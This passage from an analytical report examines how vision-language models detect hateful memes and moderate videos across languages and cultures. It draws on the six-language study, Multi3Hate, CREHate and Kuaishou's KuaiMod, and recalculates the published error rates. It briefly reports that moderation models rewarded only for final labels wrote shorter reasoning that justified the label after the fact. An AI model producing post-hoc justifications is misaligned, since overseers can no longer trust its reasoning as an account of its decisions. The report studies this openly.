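Gemini leads on the Arabic memes and trails on the English ones. If general models mainly lacked non-Western knowledge, we would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL was trained on about 2,100 Arabic memes and 8,500 English ones. Gemini's Arabic score is also above the 0.709 that Prop2Hate reported for its own text-and-image detector.

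The two studies used different test memes, so gaps of this size are only suggestive. About a quarter of Shahroor and colleagues' Arabic test memes were hateful, a higher share than in the six-language study, and F1 depends on that share. But with Gemini's error rates, macro-F1 would still be about 0.76 if a quarter of the memes were hateful, so the difference in shares does not explain Gemini's lead.

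### Similar scores, different errors

Gemini's scores were fairly even, but its errors were not. With English instructions and no examples, its results were as follows:

| Language | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.756 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.676 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.651 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| English | 0.650 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.635 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
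| Bengali | 0.610 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The German and Bengali scores differ by only 0.025, but Gemini flagged most of the acceptable German memes and hardly any of the acceptable Bengali ones. It missed 9% of the hateful German memes and 70% of the hateful Bengali ones. A service that used the same prompt in both languages would remove too many German memes and too few Bengali ones. A different cut-off for each language might correct some of this, but the prompt was for a label only, so there was no score to apply a cut-off to.

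Gemini's best macro-F1 was in Arabic, where it missed half of the hateful memes. To see what this means in practice, it helps to know how many memes were in the test. The two versions of CogVLM2 offer a clue. With Arabic instructions and no examples, both scored exactly 0.0863, which is what a model gets by flagging everything in a set of 307 memes of which 29 are hateful. Since 307 is a tenth of the Arabic dataset, the team probably tested on a tenth of it. The following counts fit that test set and reproduce the published F1 scores for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini:

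| Arabic memes, English instructions, no examples | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes caught, out of 29 | 15 | 25 |
| Acceptable memes flagged, out of 278 | 10 | 60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.756 | 0.655 |

Gemini scores better because it wrongly flags far fewer memes, which would matter a great deal for automatic removal. GPT-4o-mini might be the better choice for a review queue. Moderators would have to review 85 memes instead of 25, but only four hateful ones would be missed, compared with 14.

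The test includes only 29 hateful memes, so each miss adds more than three percentage points to the false negative rate. The memes also come from a collection of Arabic propaganda that researchers later labelled for hate, so they may not resemble the hateful memes Arabic speakers usually see. *AHA-Memes* would allow a larger repeat of the test, with 5,000 hand-labelled Arabic memes and separate labels for the type of hate and the group it targets.

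Wang and colleagues conclude that the models converge on Western safety norms. The scores in the first table of this subsection give little support for that, since Gemini did better in Arabic than in English. They do not refute it either, because the Arabic dataset may be easier. The argument for a Western bias rests mainly on individual memes and on how the models responded to different instructions.

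### Instructions in the local language

The paper's abstract says that prompts in the native language and worked examples both "significantly enhance detection". Its tables support this for examples much more than for native-language prompts. The mean macro-F1 scores over the six languages were:

| Model | English prompt, no examples | Native prompt, no examples | English prompt, one example per label | Native prompt, one example per label |
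|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

Without examples, native-language prompts lowered the mean score for five of the seven models. They hardly changed Gemini's, and only InstructBLIP clearly benefited. Llama's drop is smaller here than in the paper because this report uses 0.557, the average of Llama's six scores with English prompts, instead of the paper's stated mean of 0.574.

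The two CogVLM2 models' scores fell the most. In Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian, both versions scored exactly the same as a model that flags every meme. They had apparently stopped classifying when the instructions were not in English, so these scores are weak evidence of what they know about those cultures. None of the six languages is Chinese, which makes the Chinese version's result less surprising.

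Wang and colleagues attribute the models' ranking mainly to scale. But both versions of CogVLM2, which have 19 billion parameters, scored below Qwen2.5-VL, which has seven billion, so the range of languages in the training data may matter more than size.

Switching from English to Arabic instructions raised the share of acceptable Arabic memes that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged from 22% to 57%, while the share of hateful memes it missed fell from 14% to 7%. Adding one example per label to the Arabic prompt reduced the false positive rate to 10%, but the model then missed 36% of the hateful memes. The examples made it more cautious about flagging memes of either kind, which accounts for some of the drop in false positives.

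The paper's explanation is that Arabic instructions make the model react to sensitive words, whereas English ones lead it to consider the context. This fits the Arabic figures, but native-language prompts lowered GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate in Bengali, Italian and Spanish (from 0.25 to 0.06 in Italian). If native-language prompts generally made the model react to keywords, it should have flagged more acceptable memes in those languages too. No experiment in the study separates keyword reactions from other possible causes, such as poorly translated instructions.

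### Do the two sets of results agree?

The published error rates and F1 scores come from the same tests, so it should be possible to calculate one from the other. In German, this works in every case for Gemini, Llama and Qwen, although one of Gemini's scores fits only if two hateful memes went unscored. For GPT-4o-mini, it works for three of the four prompts, but not for the native prompt without examples.

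The same combination causes trouble in Arabic. On 307 memes, a false positive rate of 0.57 and a false negative rate of 0.07 would give a macro-F1 of about 0.43, but the paper reports 0.316. With the same false negative rate, GPT-4o-mini would have had to flag about 73% of the acceptable memes to score that low. Both figures indicate that the Arabic prompt made the model flag far too much, but the reported rise in the false positive rate from 0.22 to 0.57 is imprecise.

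The English memes provide a simpler check, because their native prompt is the English prompt. The F1 table correctly gives each model the same zero-shot score under both headings, but the error table lists a false positive rate for GPT-4o-mini of 0.45 under one heading and 0.29 under the other. Either the team ran the test twice and got quite different results, or one of the figures is wrong. Either way, a change of a few points in another language is weak evidence that the prompt had an effect.

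None of the German error rates for InstructBLIP and both versions of CogVLM2 match the F1 scores. With native prompts, CogVLM2 has the F1 score of a model that flags everything. Such a model would have a false positive rate of 1, but the error table gives 0.25 for one version and 0.28 for the other. The error rates of these three models are best left out of any comparison.

### How nineteen German memes affect the averages

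The means give German the same weight as every other language, but its test set seems to have been tiny. For Gemini, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen, the false positive rates are close to multiples of one eighth, and almost all the false negative rates are close to multiples of one eleventh. This suggests that the test set had eight acceptable and eleven hateful memes, about a tenth of the 179 German memes in the dataset.

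Gemini's German score rose from 0.635 to 0.708 when the instructions changed from English to German. On 19 memes, this corresponds to one acceptable meme that it no longer flagged. Without German, Gemini's mean falls from 0.668 to 0.664 with native-language prompts, so whether these prompts appear to help or harm the best model in the study depends on that one meme.

Llama's gain from examples also comes mostly from German. With English instructions, adding examples raised its mean score across the six languages by 0.095. Its German score rose from 0.367 to 0.725, while the mean gain over the other five languages was 0.043.

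### What the worked examples add

Two native speakers of each language, both familiar with its memes, independently picked a typical hateful meme and a typical harmless one, then agreed on a final pair. The team used the same pair for every test in that language. Wang and colleagues regard these examples as a cultural intervention. InstructBLIP, the weakest model, gained most from them. Its mean score rose from 0.314 to 0.583 with English instructions, while Gemini's hardly changed.

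Like fine-tuning, examples can also help without adding cultural knowledge, by showing the answer format and what counts as harmful in the dataset. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.081 on English memes and an average of 0.026 in the other five languages. Llama gained 0.100 in English, more than twice its average in Arabic, Bengali, Italian and Spanish. If the examples helped mainly through their cultural content, the gains would probably be smaller in English, because these models already know English-language culture well.

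The team did not compare local examples with equally clear examples from another language, which could have isolated the cultural part. It also did not try different local pairs, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. One pair can easily mislead a model. In Italian, for example, adding examples to an English prompt lowered Gemini's score by 0.093 and Llama's by 0.128.

The abstract is better supported if native instructions and local examples are treated as a single change. Compared with English instructions and no examples, the combination raised the mean for all seven models, by 0.02 for Gemini, 0.28 for InstructBLIP, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other five. For a service that already employs moderators who speak the language, choosing a few examples adds almost no expense, so even a small gain may justify it. The service would still have to check how the examples affect each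 kind of error.

### Translating captions before detection

Many moderation systems translate a post into English before they classify it. Wang and colleagues imitated this by using Google Translate to put every caption into English and each of the other languages. They left the pictures unchanged, including any words in them. All the models scored highest on the original captions.

Translation can cause false alarms, as it did with the Arabic caption from the couple's quarrel, "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers understand it as something like "you've scared me off dating", because the verb is weaker than "hate" is in English. Google Translate used the literal equivalent, so the translated caption combined a word for hatred with a group defined by gender, which English safety training teaches models to flag. The error came from the translation rather than the model's comprehension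 of English.

Translation can also hide hate. According to Wang and colleagues, Bengali captions often lost their sarcasm in translation and became bland statements, and references in Arabic dialects to regional politics became neutral phrases. Gold and colleagues found a similar risk when they translated English memes into German. One caption alluded to the Holocaust through the word "camp". "Lager" preserves the allusion, but the borrowed word "Camp", which a German might use for a holiday site, does not.

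How much of the fall in scores comes from such losses of meaning is less certain. Two native speakers per language pair rated 50 translated captions on a scale from 1 to 4. Wang and colleagues report these averages for meaning:

| Translation into English from | Meaning preserved (4 = best) |
|---|---|
| German | 4.00 |
| Arabic | 3.75 |
| Italian | 3.11 |
| Bengali | 3.00 |
| Spanish | 2.89 |

They argue that the translations were linguistically correct but less reliable in meaning. Yet in eight of the nine language pairs they rated, including translations out of English, the average ratings for correctness and meaning were identical. German captions kept their meaning perfectly by this measure when translated into English, but the paper reports lower scores for translated captions there too. The German captions were probably translated from English in the first place, so translating them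 back should have done little harm.

The design of the test may also explain the lower scores. The words in the picture stayed in the original language while the prompt contained a translation, so a model often received the same text in two languages, which may have confused the weaker models. This would also explain why translation between two non-English languages lowered scores, which English safety training cannot easily account for. A moderation service could instead supply both the original caption and the translation, but the study did not test this.

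Other results suggest that translation does less harm when a classifier has been trained on translated text. In the Indian meme competition, the winning team trained its text classifier on Gemini's English translations. In Singapore, adding character recognition and translation improved the trained LLaVA-NeXT model and hardly affected the trained Qwen2-VL. A classifier trained on translations can learn that a particular English phrase is usually harmless when it comes from an Arabic joke, while a general model that sees only the translated caption hasn't had that training.

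Wang and colleagues recommend deploying small models trained on local memes together with a general model that covers the rest, but they did not test this combination. The hybrid system that won the Indian competition gives the idea some support, although its official score covered more than abuse.

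## Annotators in five countries: whose judgement the models follow

The six-language study used different memes for each language, so it can't show whether people in different countries would judge the same meme differently. Multi3Hate can, because Bui and colleagues showed the same 300 memes, each in five languages, to native speakers in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. They then compared the annotators' labels with the answers of five general models. The models usually matched the American labels best. This may be partly because the models flagged few memes and the American annotators flagged the fewest of the five groups.

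### Making and labelling the memes

The captions come from memegenerator.net, a website where users add text to picture templates. The team chose 45 templates on 15 topics within religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people and political issues. They ran each caption through Llama 3, Meta's language model, once alone and once with a written description of the picture. They looked for captions that Llama 3 classified as hate speech only with the description, so that models would need the image to judge the meme. Two English speakers also screened out wordplay, which translates badly.

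Google Translate produced German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin versions, which two native speakers of each language checked and corrected. In a trial round, two annotators labelled each of 450 memes. The team then picked the final 300 so that the two had agreed on "hate speech" for 40%, agreed on "not hate speech" for 40%, and disagreed on the remaining 20%.

For the main round, the team recruited 445 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each was a national of one of the five countries, had spent most of their life there and did not identify with a second culture. They saw the memes in their own language, along with the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people because of their religion, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. At least five people per country labelled each meme, and a majority vote decided the label.

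### How much the countries disagreed

All five countries gave the same label to only 44% of the memes. One country differed from the other four on 30%, and the remaining 26% split three to two. On average, two countries' labels matched on 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most, at 78%, and the United States and India least, at 67%.

Even if nationality made no difference, majority labels based on only five votes each would sometimes differ. To estimate how often, the team ignored nationality, drew two random groups of five votes for each meme, and compared their majority labels. Over 30,000 repetitions, these mixed groups disagreed on 21% of the memes on average. Disagreement was about five points higher than this between countries, and twelve points higher between Americans and Indians.

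Those differences probably understate the effect of nationality. A mixed group contains people from several countries, so national differences also make its majority less stable. Comparing two groups of Americans would give a better baseline, but each meme had only about five American votes, too few to form two such groups.

People within a country also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States. When about half of the votes are for hate speech, an alpha of 0.47 means two randomly chosen American annotators agree on roughly 73% of the memes. Many national labels must therefore have been decided by narrow majorities that another five people from the same country might reverse. This also limits how well any model can match the labels.

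Agreement between countries also varied by topic, averaging 78% on religion but 61% on transgender people. American and Chinese labels matched on only eight of the 19 memes about transgender people (42%), though this is a small sample.

### Why Americans and Indians disagreed

Bui and colleagues asked seven people to explain the memes whose American and Indian labels differed. All seven spoke Hindi and English, and had been born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. One author reduced their written answers to 37 codes, a second person independently assigned the codes again, and the team grouped the codes into six themes.

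Social norms and sensitivity about minority groups accounted for 53.6% of the explanations. One participant wrote that Americans might think a meme mocked an immigrant or a person of colour, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. Another 31% concerned historical and political context or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. The rest were ambiguous cases (10.3%) and translation errors (5.2%).

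If these proportions are right, knowing every reference would not be enough for a model to match the annotators in both countries, because more than half of the disagreements resemble policy gaps.

However, the share of disagreements attributed to culture may be too high. The participants knew that the two countries had disagreed, which encouraged cultural explanations. The mixed groups also disagreed on 21% of the memes, so chance and personal differences probably account for more than the tenth of disagreements classified as ambiguous. Asking the same seven people about memes on which two mixed groups disagreed would have shown how readily they found cultural reasons.

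### Which labels the models matched

The main tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL 72B, LLaVA OneVision 73B and InternVL2 76B. All five date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the general models of late 2026. Each model received the United Nations definition and had to choose between "hate" and "non-hate". The team averaged the results over six versions of the prompt, which varied the wording and the order of the two answers.

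Five models, five meme languages and two kinds of input (the meme alone, or the meme with its caption typed out) make 50 combinations. With English prompts, the models matched American labels best in 42 combinations. They matched Indian labels worst in 30 and Chinese labels worst in 19. The highest score was GPT-4o's 75.8% match with American labels on English memes without typed captions. On the same memes, it matched 63.1% of the Indian labels.

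All 42 results depend on the same 300 memes and the same American votes, so they are not separate confirmations. The significance tests don't solve this problem, because they appear to compare scores across the six prompts. That shows whether a difference would hold if the prompt were reworded, but not whether it would hold for other memes.

Changing the prompt language did not remove the pattern. When GPT-4o received the memes and instructions in Hindi, it matched 72.8% of the American labels and 64.9% of the Indian ones. Naming the country in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's match with that country's labels by 1.2 to 2.8 points. A model may not be able to work out from a country's name alone which of its usual judgements to change.

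The pattern was also weaker in small models. Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B both matched Mexican labels slightly better than American ones.

### Do the models share American values or just flag little?

American annotators labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, the lowest share of the five countries. A model that never flagged anything would therefore match American labels best, without understanding a single meme:

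| | United States | Mexico | Germany | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes labelled hateful | 51% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 63% |
| Match for a model that never flags | 49% | 45% | 41% | 40% | 37% |
| Match for Qwen2-VL 72B, caption without image | 61.9% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 51.5% | 49.4% |
| Match for GPT-4o, English memes | 75.8% | 69.2% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 68.7% |

The results for captions without images fit this explanation well. Llama 3 had helped select captions that seemed harmless on their own, so a model that saw only the captions should flag few of them. The scores of four of the five large models ranked the countries exactly by how few memes their annotators had flagged. Qwen2-VL scored 11 to 13 points above the never-flagging model in every country, so it shows almost no preference for American judgements once the difference in flag rates is removed.

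The main results show similar signs. When InternVL2 was given the Hindi memes without typed captions, its scores in all five countries were within four points of those of a model that never flags a meme. Mexican annotators flagged the second-fewest memes, and their labels were the best match in six of the eight combinations in which American labels were not.

The memes on which two countries disagree can help show whether a model follows American values or just flags few memes. American and Indian labels differed on about 99 memes. Based on the two countries' flag rates, Indians alone flagged about 63 of these and Americans alone about 36. A model that shared American norms would tend to flag the 36 and pass the 63. A lenient model with no preference between the countries would flag a similarly small proportion of each group, and therefore more of the memes that only Indians flagged.

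The published percentages allow a rough version of this test. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched American labels 12.7 points more often than Indian ones, a difference of about 38 memes. It must therefore have agreed with the Americans on about 69 of the 99 disputed memes and with the Indians on about 30. If it had flagged none of the 99, it would have agreed with the Americans on only 63. So it flagged five or six more of the 36 memes that only the Americans flagged than of the 63 that only the Indians flagged. Leniency alone would have led it to flag more from the Indian group, because that group is larger.

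The same calculation gives about five for Qwen2-VL 72B. But Gemini, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2 flagged three to five more of the Indian-only memes, and GPT-4o flagged about seven more when the memes were in Hindi. Leniency could explain these results. It could also explain GPT-4o's smaller leads for American labels over German and Chinese ones, because GPT-4o flagged about seven more German-only memes, and about seven more Chinese-only memes, than American-only ones. All these counts assume that nearly all of the models' answers were valid.

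Annotator leniency can't explain GPT-4o's low agreement with Indian annotators. German and Indian annotators flagged almost the same share of memes, but GPT-4o matched the German labels nine points more often than the Indian ones on the English memes. Overall, the evidence that GPT-4o fits Indian judgements poorly is stronger than the evidence that it fits American ones best.

A full test needs the models' answers to each meme, or at least the share that each model flagged, but the paper reports only accuracy. Bui and colleagues have published the dataset, so other researchers could rerun the three open models and calculate false positive and false negative rates against each country's labels. They could also set a separate cut-off for each country, so that a model flags 51% of the memes when compared with American annotators and 63% with Chinese annotators. If American labels still matched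 best, a low flag rate would not be the reason.

A small fine-tuning experiment in the paper also suggests that flag rates matter. Without training, Qwen2-VL 7B matched 62.3% of the Indian labels. Training on Indian labels raised this to 69.4%, training on Chinese labels to 68.8%, and training on American labels to 65.9%. Each country's own labels worked best for that country, though for China they beat Indian labels by only 0.1 points. Much of the improvement did not depend on using the matching country's labels, and some of it may have come from learning to flag more often.

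### Who and what the dataset leaves out

Although the annotators came from five countries, the memes came from one mainly English-language website. The team also took its political topics from a list of cultural issues in the 2024 American election. Wang and colleagues criticise the dataset for its English-language origins. A Hindi version of an American joke may be a poor test of whether a model can recognise harmful content that Indians post about one another.

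The team deliberately included memes on which its trial annotators had disagreed, so people would probably agree more often about posts in an ordinary feed, most of which are plainly harmless.

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that country is only a rough stand-in for culture. The national groups also differed in education and age, which could explain some of the apparent differences between countries. About 60% of the Chinese annotators had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 17% of the Americans. Nearly three quarters of the Mexicans were in their twenties, compared with 29% of the Americans.

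Majority voting hides disagreement within each country, because a meme that three of five Indian annotators consider hateful gets the same label as one that all five consider hateful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that people within the same community hold different attitudes towards reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use for themselves. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that crowd workers' demographics influenced how they labelled posts about American elections.

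### CREHate and later studies with several cultures

Multi3Hate follows the design of CREHate, an earlier dataset of text posts that Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. CREHate contains 1,580 English posts, and five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post. Since everyone read the same English text, translation can't explain the disagreements.

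Labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% on average, compared with 81% for groups of mixed nationality, so nationality made less difference than in Multi3Hate. Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries, from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74% for Singapore and South Africa.

CREHate also gives some idea of what Multi3Hate misses by using memes from one website. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an existing, largely American collection. They found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube for terms suggested by people in the four other countries. Countries agreed on 80% of the first group and 76% of the second. In one disagreement, Australians and Britons labelled a Singaporean comment about "holier than thou" Malays as hateful, but Singaporeans did not.

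A November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Inconsistent labelling in Singapore might explain the gap, so the team looked at posts on which all five annotators from a country had agreed. On these, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. Inconsistent labelling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the flag-rate objection still applies, because a model can be too strict or too lenient for one country even when its annotators are unanimous. As with Multi3Hate, naming the country in the prompt did not help.

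A larger analysis addresses the problem that annotators from different countries also differ in other ways. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets that recorded raters' demographics and countries. The datasets include CREHate but contain no memes. The researchers grouped countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. After accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity, they found that a rater's country group improved predictions of their ratings in six of the eight datasets.

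The effect was small. In those six datasets, adding the cultural groups reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 1% to 19%, and by 1% in CREHate. This analysis covered how readily people flag content in general. Culture can matter more for particular items, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one of four broad value groups would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of the items in most datasets met this description, falling to about 3% with a stricter threshold for certainty.

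The team also tested whether newer language models could stand in for raters from each group. On two text datasets, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano did better than a rule that labels everything unsafe, but they did not do so consistently on a third, which had ratings from all four groups. These newer models therefore still had difficulty predicting different cultures' judgements, as the models of 2024 had, although both were small and the test did not involve images.

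### Is there one correct label?

A model's accuracy can only be measured against some standard. The studies above treat each country's majority judgement as correct for that country, while a global platform usually has one written policy. There is evidence in favour of both local labels and common standards.

The main argument for local labels is that a pooled vote can override a group's judgement. The third dataset in the model test, *D3CODE* (2024), collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. One of its items is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values considered it harmful, but all five from one group of countries with traditional values did. A majority vote of all 13 would label the comment acceptable. Saakyan and colleagues argue that labels which leave out a cultural group will miss content that is unsafe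 for that group.

But a national majority can also override the views of minorities within a country. Of the annotators in India who labelled Multi3Hate, 61% were Hindu and 21% Muslim. A typical panel of five would include only one Muslim, whom the other four could outvote on a meme attacking Muslims. A common minimum standard would protect minorities whose neighbours see nothing wrong with insulting them. *D3CODE* relates disagreement about offensiveness to individuals' moral values as well as their culture, which makes it harder to justify treating a country as having one view.

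Common standards also seem practical for the most serious content. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled tweets in eight languages, all using Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. They agreed most on extreme hate and only moderately on borderline cases. A study of online comments in Singapore, *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), found that the targets of hate differed between English, Chinese and Malay, while the moral language was much the same. A common rule could therefore cover many local forms of hate if whoever applies it recognises the targets. But the language models used as annotators in that study differed in how much hate they identified, so annotators can share a definition and still apply different thresholds.

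These arguments partly concern different kinds of disagreement. Only the German annotators labelled the meme about New Year in Cologne hateful. It alludes to the night of 31 December 2015, after which police received about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. The events set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. Many of the other annotators may not have known the reference, so their labels are weak evidence that their countries have a different standard. The disagreement over jokes about brown people is different, because an American and an Indian could know the same facts and still judge such a joke differently.

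Researchers could measure how common each kind of disagreement is by explaining the references to annotators in all five countries and asking them to label the memes again. A platform would need only local knowledge to apply a common rule to the memes they then agreed on, but it would have to decide whose standard to use for the rest.

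## Platform cases: models trained on a service's own moderation decisions

A platform's moderators apply its standard thousands of times a day, and each decision they record is an example of what the platform does or doesn't allow. A model trained on these records could learn both the local references and the platform's own threshold. In tests that companies have published, such models beat general ones by wide margins. However, the companies chose the test videos, sometimes in ways that made the trained model's task easier. The general models also made very different errors from one test to the next.

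The most fully described case is KuaiMod, the model that Lu and colleagues built for the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou.

### Kuaishou's cases

Kuaishou's manual guidelines are meant to define every kind of violation in detail. Lu and colleagues compare this to civil law, in which judges apply a written code. They modelled KuaiMod on common law, in which earlier cases guide later ones. They condensed the guidelines into 15 violation types in four groups: law and public safety, content ethics, prohibited commercial behaviour, and intellectual property. The model learns the boundaries from examples.

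Their benchmark has 1,000 videos. The acceptable ones came from a queue of videos that staff had already reviewed as high quality. The team kept only those that no user had reported and that had a dislike rate below 0.1%. The violating ones came from three other queues:

- videos with more than 30 user reports
- videos with a dislike rate above 50%
- videos with more than 2,000 plays and mostly negative comments (over 80%)

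Thirty experienced annotators judged the candidates, and the team kept only videos with consistent labels. The final set has 578 acceptable and 422 violating videos. Each comes with still frames, the title, a speech transcript, any on-screen text, and user comments.

The training videos came from the same four queues. When annotators could not fit one of the 50,000 training videos into the existing violation types, one of Kuaishou's models proposed a new type, and people reviewed the proposals before adding them to the list. The list grew to more than 100 types. For the comparison with other models, the team used the 24,562 videos covered by the original categories, of which 19,343 were acceptable and 5,219 violating.

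### Turning decisions into a model

The moderators' labels did not come with reasons, so the team had the 20-billion-parameter version of YuanQi, Kuaishou's own general vision-language model, write them. The model received each video with its label and explained why the label applied. It then rewrote the explanation as an analysis that runs from the evidence to the label. In each analysis, the model describes the frames, examines them together with the title and other text, and checks whether this is enough for a decision. If not, it considers the user comments. It ends with a label and the main reasons. People corrected the analyses that were illogical or attributed the label to the wrong thing.

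Training then had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the seven-billion-parameter version of YuanQi learned to reproduce these analyses. At each position, training raised the probability of the next token in the reference analysis.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, targets the mistakes that remain. The team ran the fine-tuned model several times on its training videos and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

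loss = −log σ(β [log(p_correct / q_correct) − log(p_wrong / q_wrong)])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, q is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the correct answer and halving that of the wrong one lowers the loss to 0.63.

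After deployment, user reactions determine which new cases KuaiMod learns from. The team first assumes that videos from the high-quality queue and the day's most popular videos are acceptable, and that videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments are not. When KuaiMod's judgment differs from this assumption, a person decides whether the video is acceptable. If KuaiMod was wrong, its answer becomes the incorrect answer in a new training pair. If users complained about an acceptable video, YuanQi writes an analysis of what might have upset them and why the video still complies with the rules. An update needs only a few hundred cases, so the team can run one daily.

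KuaiMod's written analyses are weak evidence of why it reaches a decision, because YuanQi was given the answer when it wrote the analyses used for training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in moderation models that researchers at Meta trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying text to copy. When the researchers rewarded only the final label, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label.

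### Results on the Kuaishou benchmark

Lu and colleagues tested some models with two labels (acceptable or violating) and others with 16 (acceptable or one of the 15 violation types). In the 16-label test, any violation label counts as a flag, even if it names the wrong type. The following counts come from the paper's percentages:

| Model | Violating videos caught, out of 422 | Acceptable videos cleared, out of 578 | Accuracy |
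|---|---|---|---|
| YuanQi-7B, untrained | 213 (50%) | 314 (54%) | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o, two labels | 338 (80%) | 424 (73%) | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o, 16 labels | 351 (83%) | 379 (66%) | 73.0% |
| InternVL-7B, fine-tuned, two labels | 344 (82%) | 479 (83%) | 82.3% |
| InternVL-7B, fine-tuned, 16 labels | 264 (63%) | 511 (88%) | 77.5% |
| KuaiMod-7B, 16 labels | 357 (85%) | 567 (98%) | 92.4% |

Two rows correct apparent mistakes in the paper. As printed, GPT-4o's two-label results show that it caught 73% of violating videos and cleared 80% of acceptable ones. That would give an accuracy of 77.3%, but the paper reports 76.2%, which is correct only if the columns for violating and acceptable content are swapped. The separate results for the four violation groups also fit this swap. In the two-label row for InternVL, an open general model that the team fine-tuned, precision and recall on violating videos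 also seem to be swapped.

GPT-4o's main fault was over-flagging. With 16 labels, it caught most of the videos that Kuaishou considers violating, only six fewer than KuaiMod, but it also wrongly flagged 199 acceptable videos, a third of the total, against KuaiMod's 11. Even for prohibited commercial behaviour, where a platform's own rules matter greatly, GPT-4o caught 46 of 55 videos and KuaiMod caught 47.

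The prompt may explain some of this. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 154 videos with two labels to choose from and 199 with 16 labels, 15 of them for violations. It also wasn't given the full written rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that having such rules helped a general model outperform Bluesky's own system.

According to the paper's text, RoBERTa, a text classifier with 500 million parameters, surpassed GPT-4o after training on Kuaishou's data. In the paper's table, however, RoBERTa scores 74.0%, below GPT-4o's 76.2% with two labels. It beats only GPT-4o's 16-label result, by one point.

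KuaiMod's lead also depends on how it was trained on Kuaishou's decisions, which can matter as much as having the decisions. InternVL, trained on the same 24,562 videos to output only the label, reached 77.5% accuracy with 16 labels, barely above GPT-4o's best result. With KuaiMod's full training method, InternVL's accuracy rose to 89.8%. Removing preference optimisation from KuaiMod lowered its accuracy to 87.4%, and removing the step-by-step analysis lowered it to 86.6%.

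### How the choice of videos favours the trained model

Staff had praised the benchmark's acceptable videos, and hardly anyone had disliked them. The violating videos had drawn reports, dislikes or angry comments. Most uploads to a video service fit neither description. For example, the benchmark would have excluded a clumsy joke that a few people dislike but that breaks no rule.

This makes the test easier, mainly for models trained on the same queues. Suppose videos in the high-quality queue tend to have better lighting and steadier camera work. A model could learn from the training set that polished videos are acceptable, and this shortcut would also work on the test. GPT-4o had no opportunity to learn it. On a random sample of uploads, the shortcut would fail and KuaiMod's lead would probably shrink.

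The team chose some violating videos because most of their comments were negative, then gave those comments to the model as input. A model can therefore learn to treat negative comments as a sign of a violation without understanding the video. Newly uploaded videos have no comments, so the benchmark may overstate how well KuaiMod would screen videos before anyone sees them.

Keeping only consistently labelled videos also removed borderline cases, where a platform's threshold is hardest to learn. KuaiMod's 92.4% accuracy is therefore best understood as its accuracy on clear cases.

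Kuaishou built both the test and the model, but its moderators are still the right people to label the videos if the question is whether a model applies Kuaishou's rules as the company does. The weakness is the selection of videos they labelled. GPT-4o's false flags are harder to excuse on this test, because it flagged a third of the videos that Kuaishou's staff and users had liked. The company has released the benchmark, without private or illegal material, so outsiders can test newer general models on it.

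TikTok's researchers have used more realistic samples. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lightweight filter discards 97.5% of videos and a vision-language model examines the rest. The researchers tested the model on 50,000 videos drawn at random from those the filter had let through. These are the videos the model handles in practice, but the test doesn't cover violations that the filter discards.

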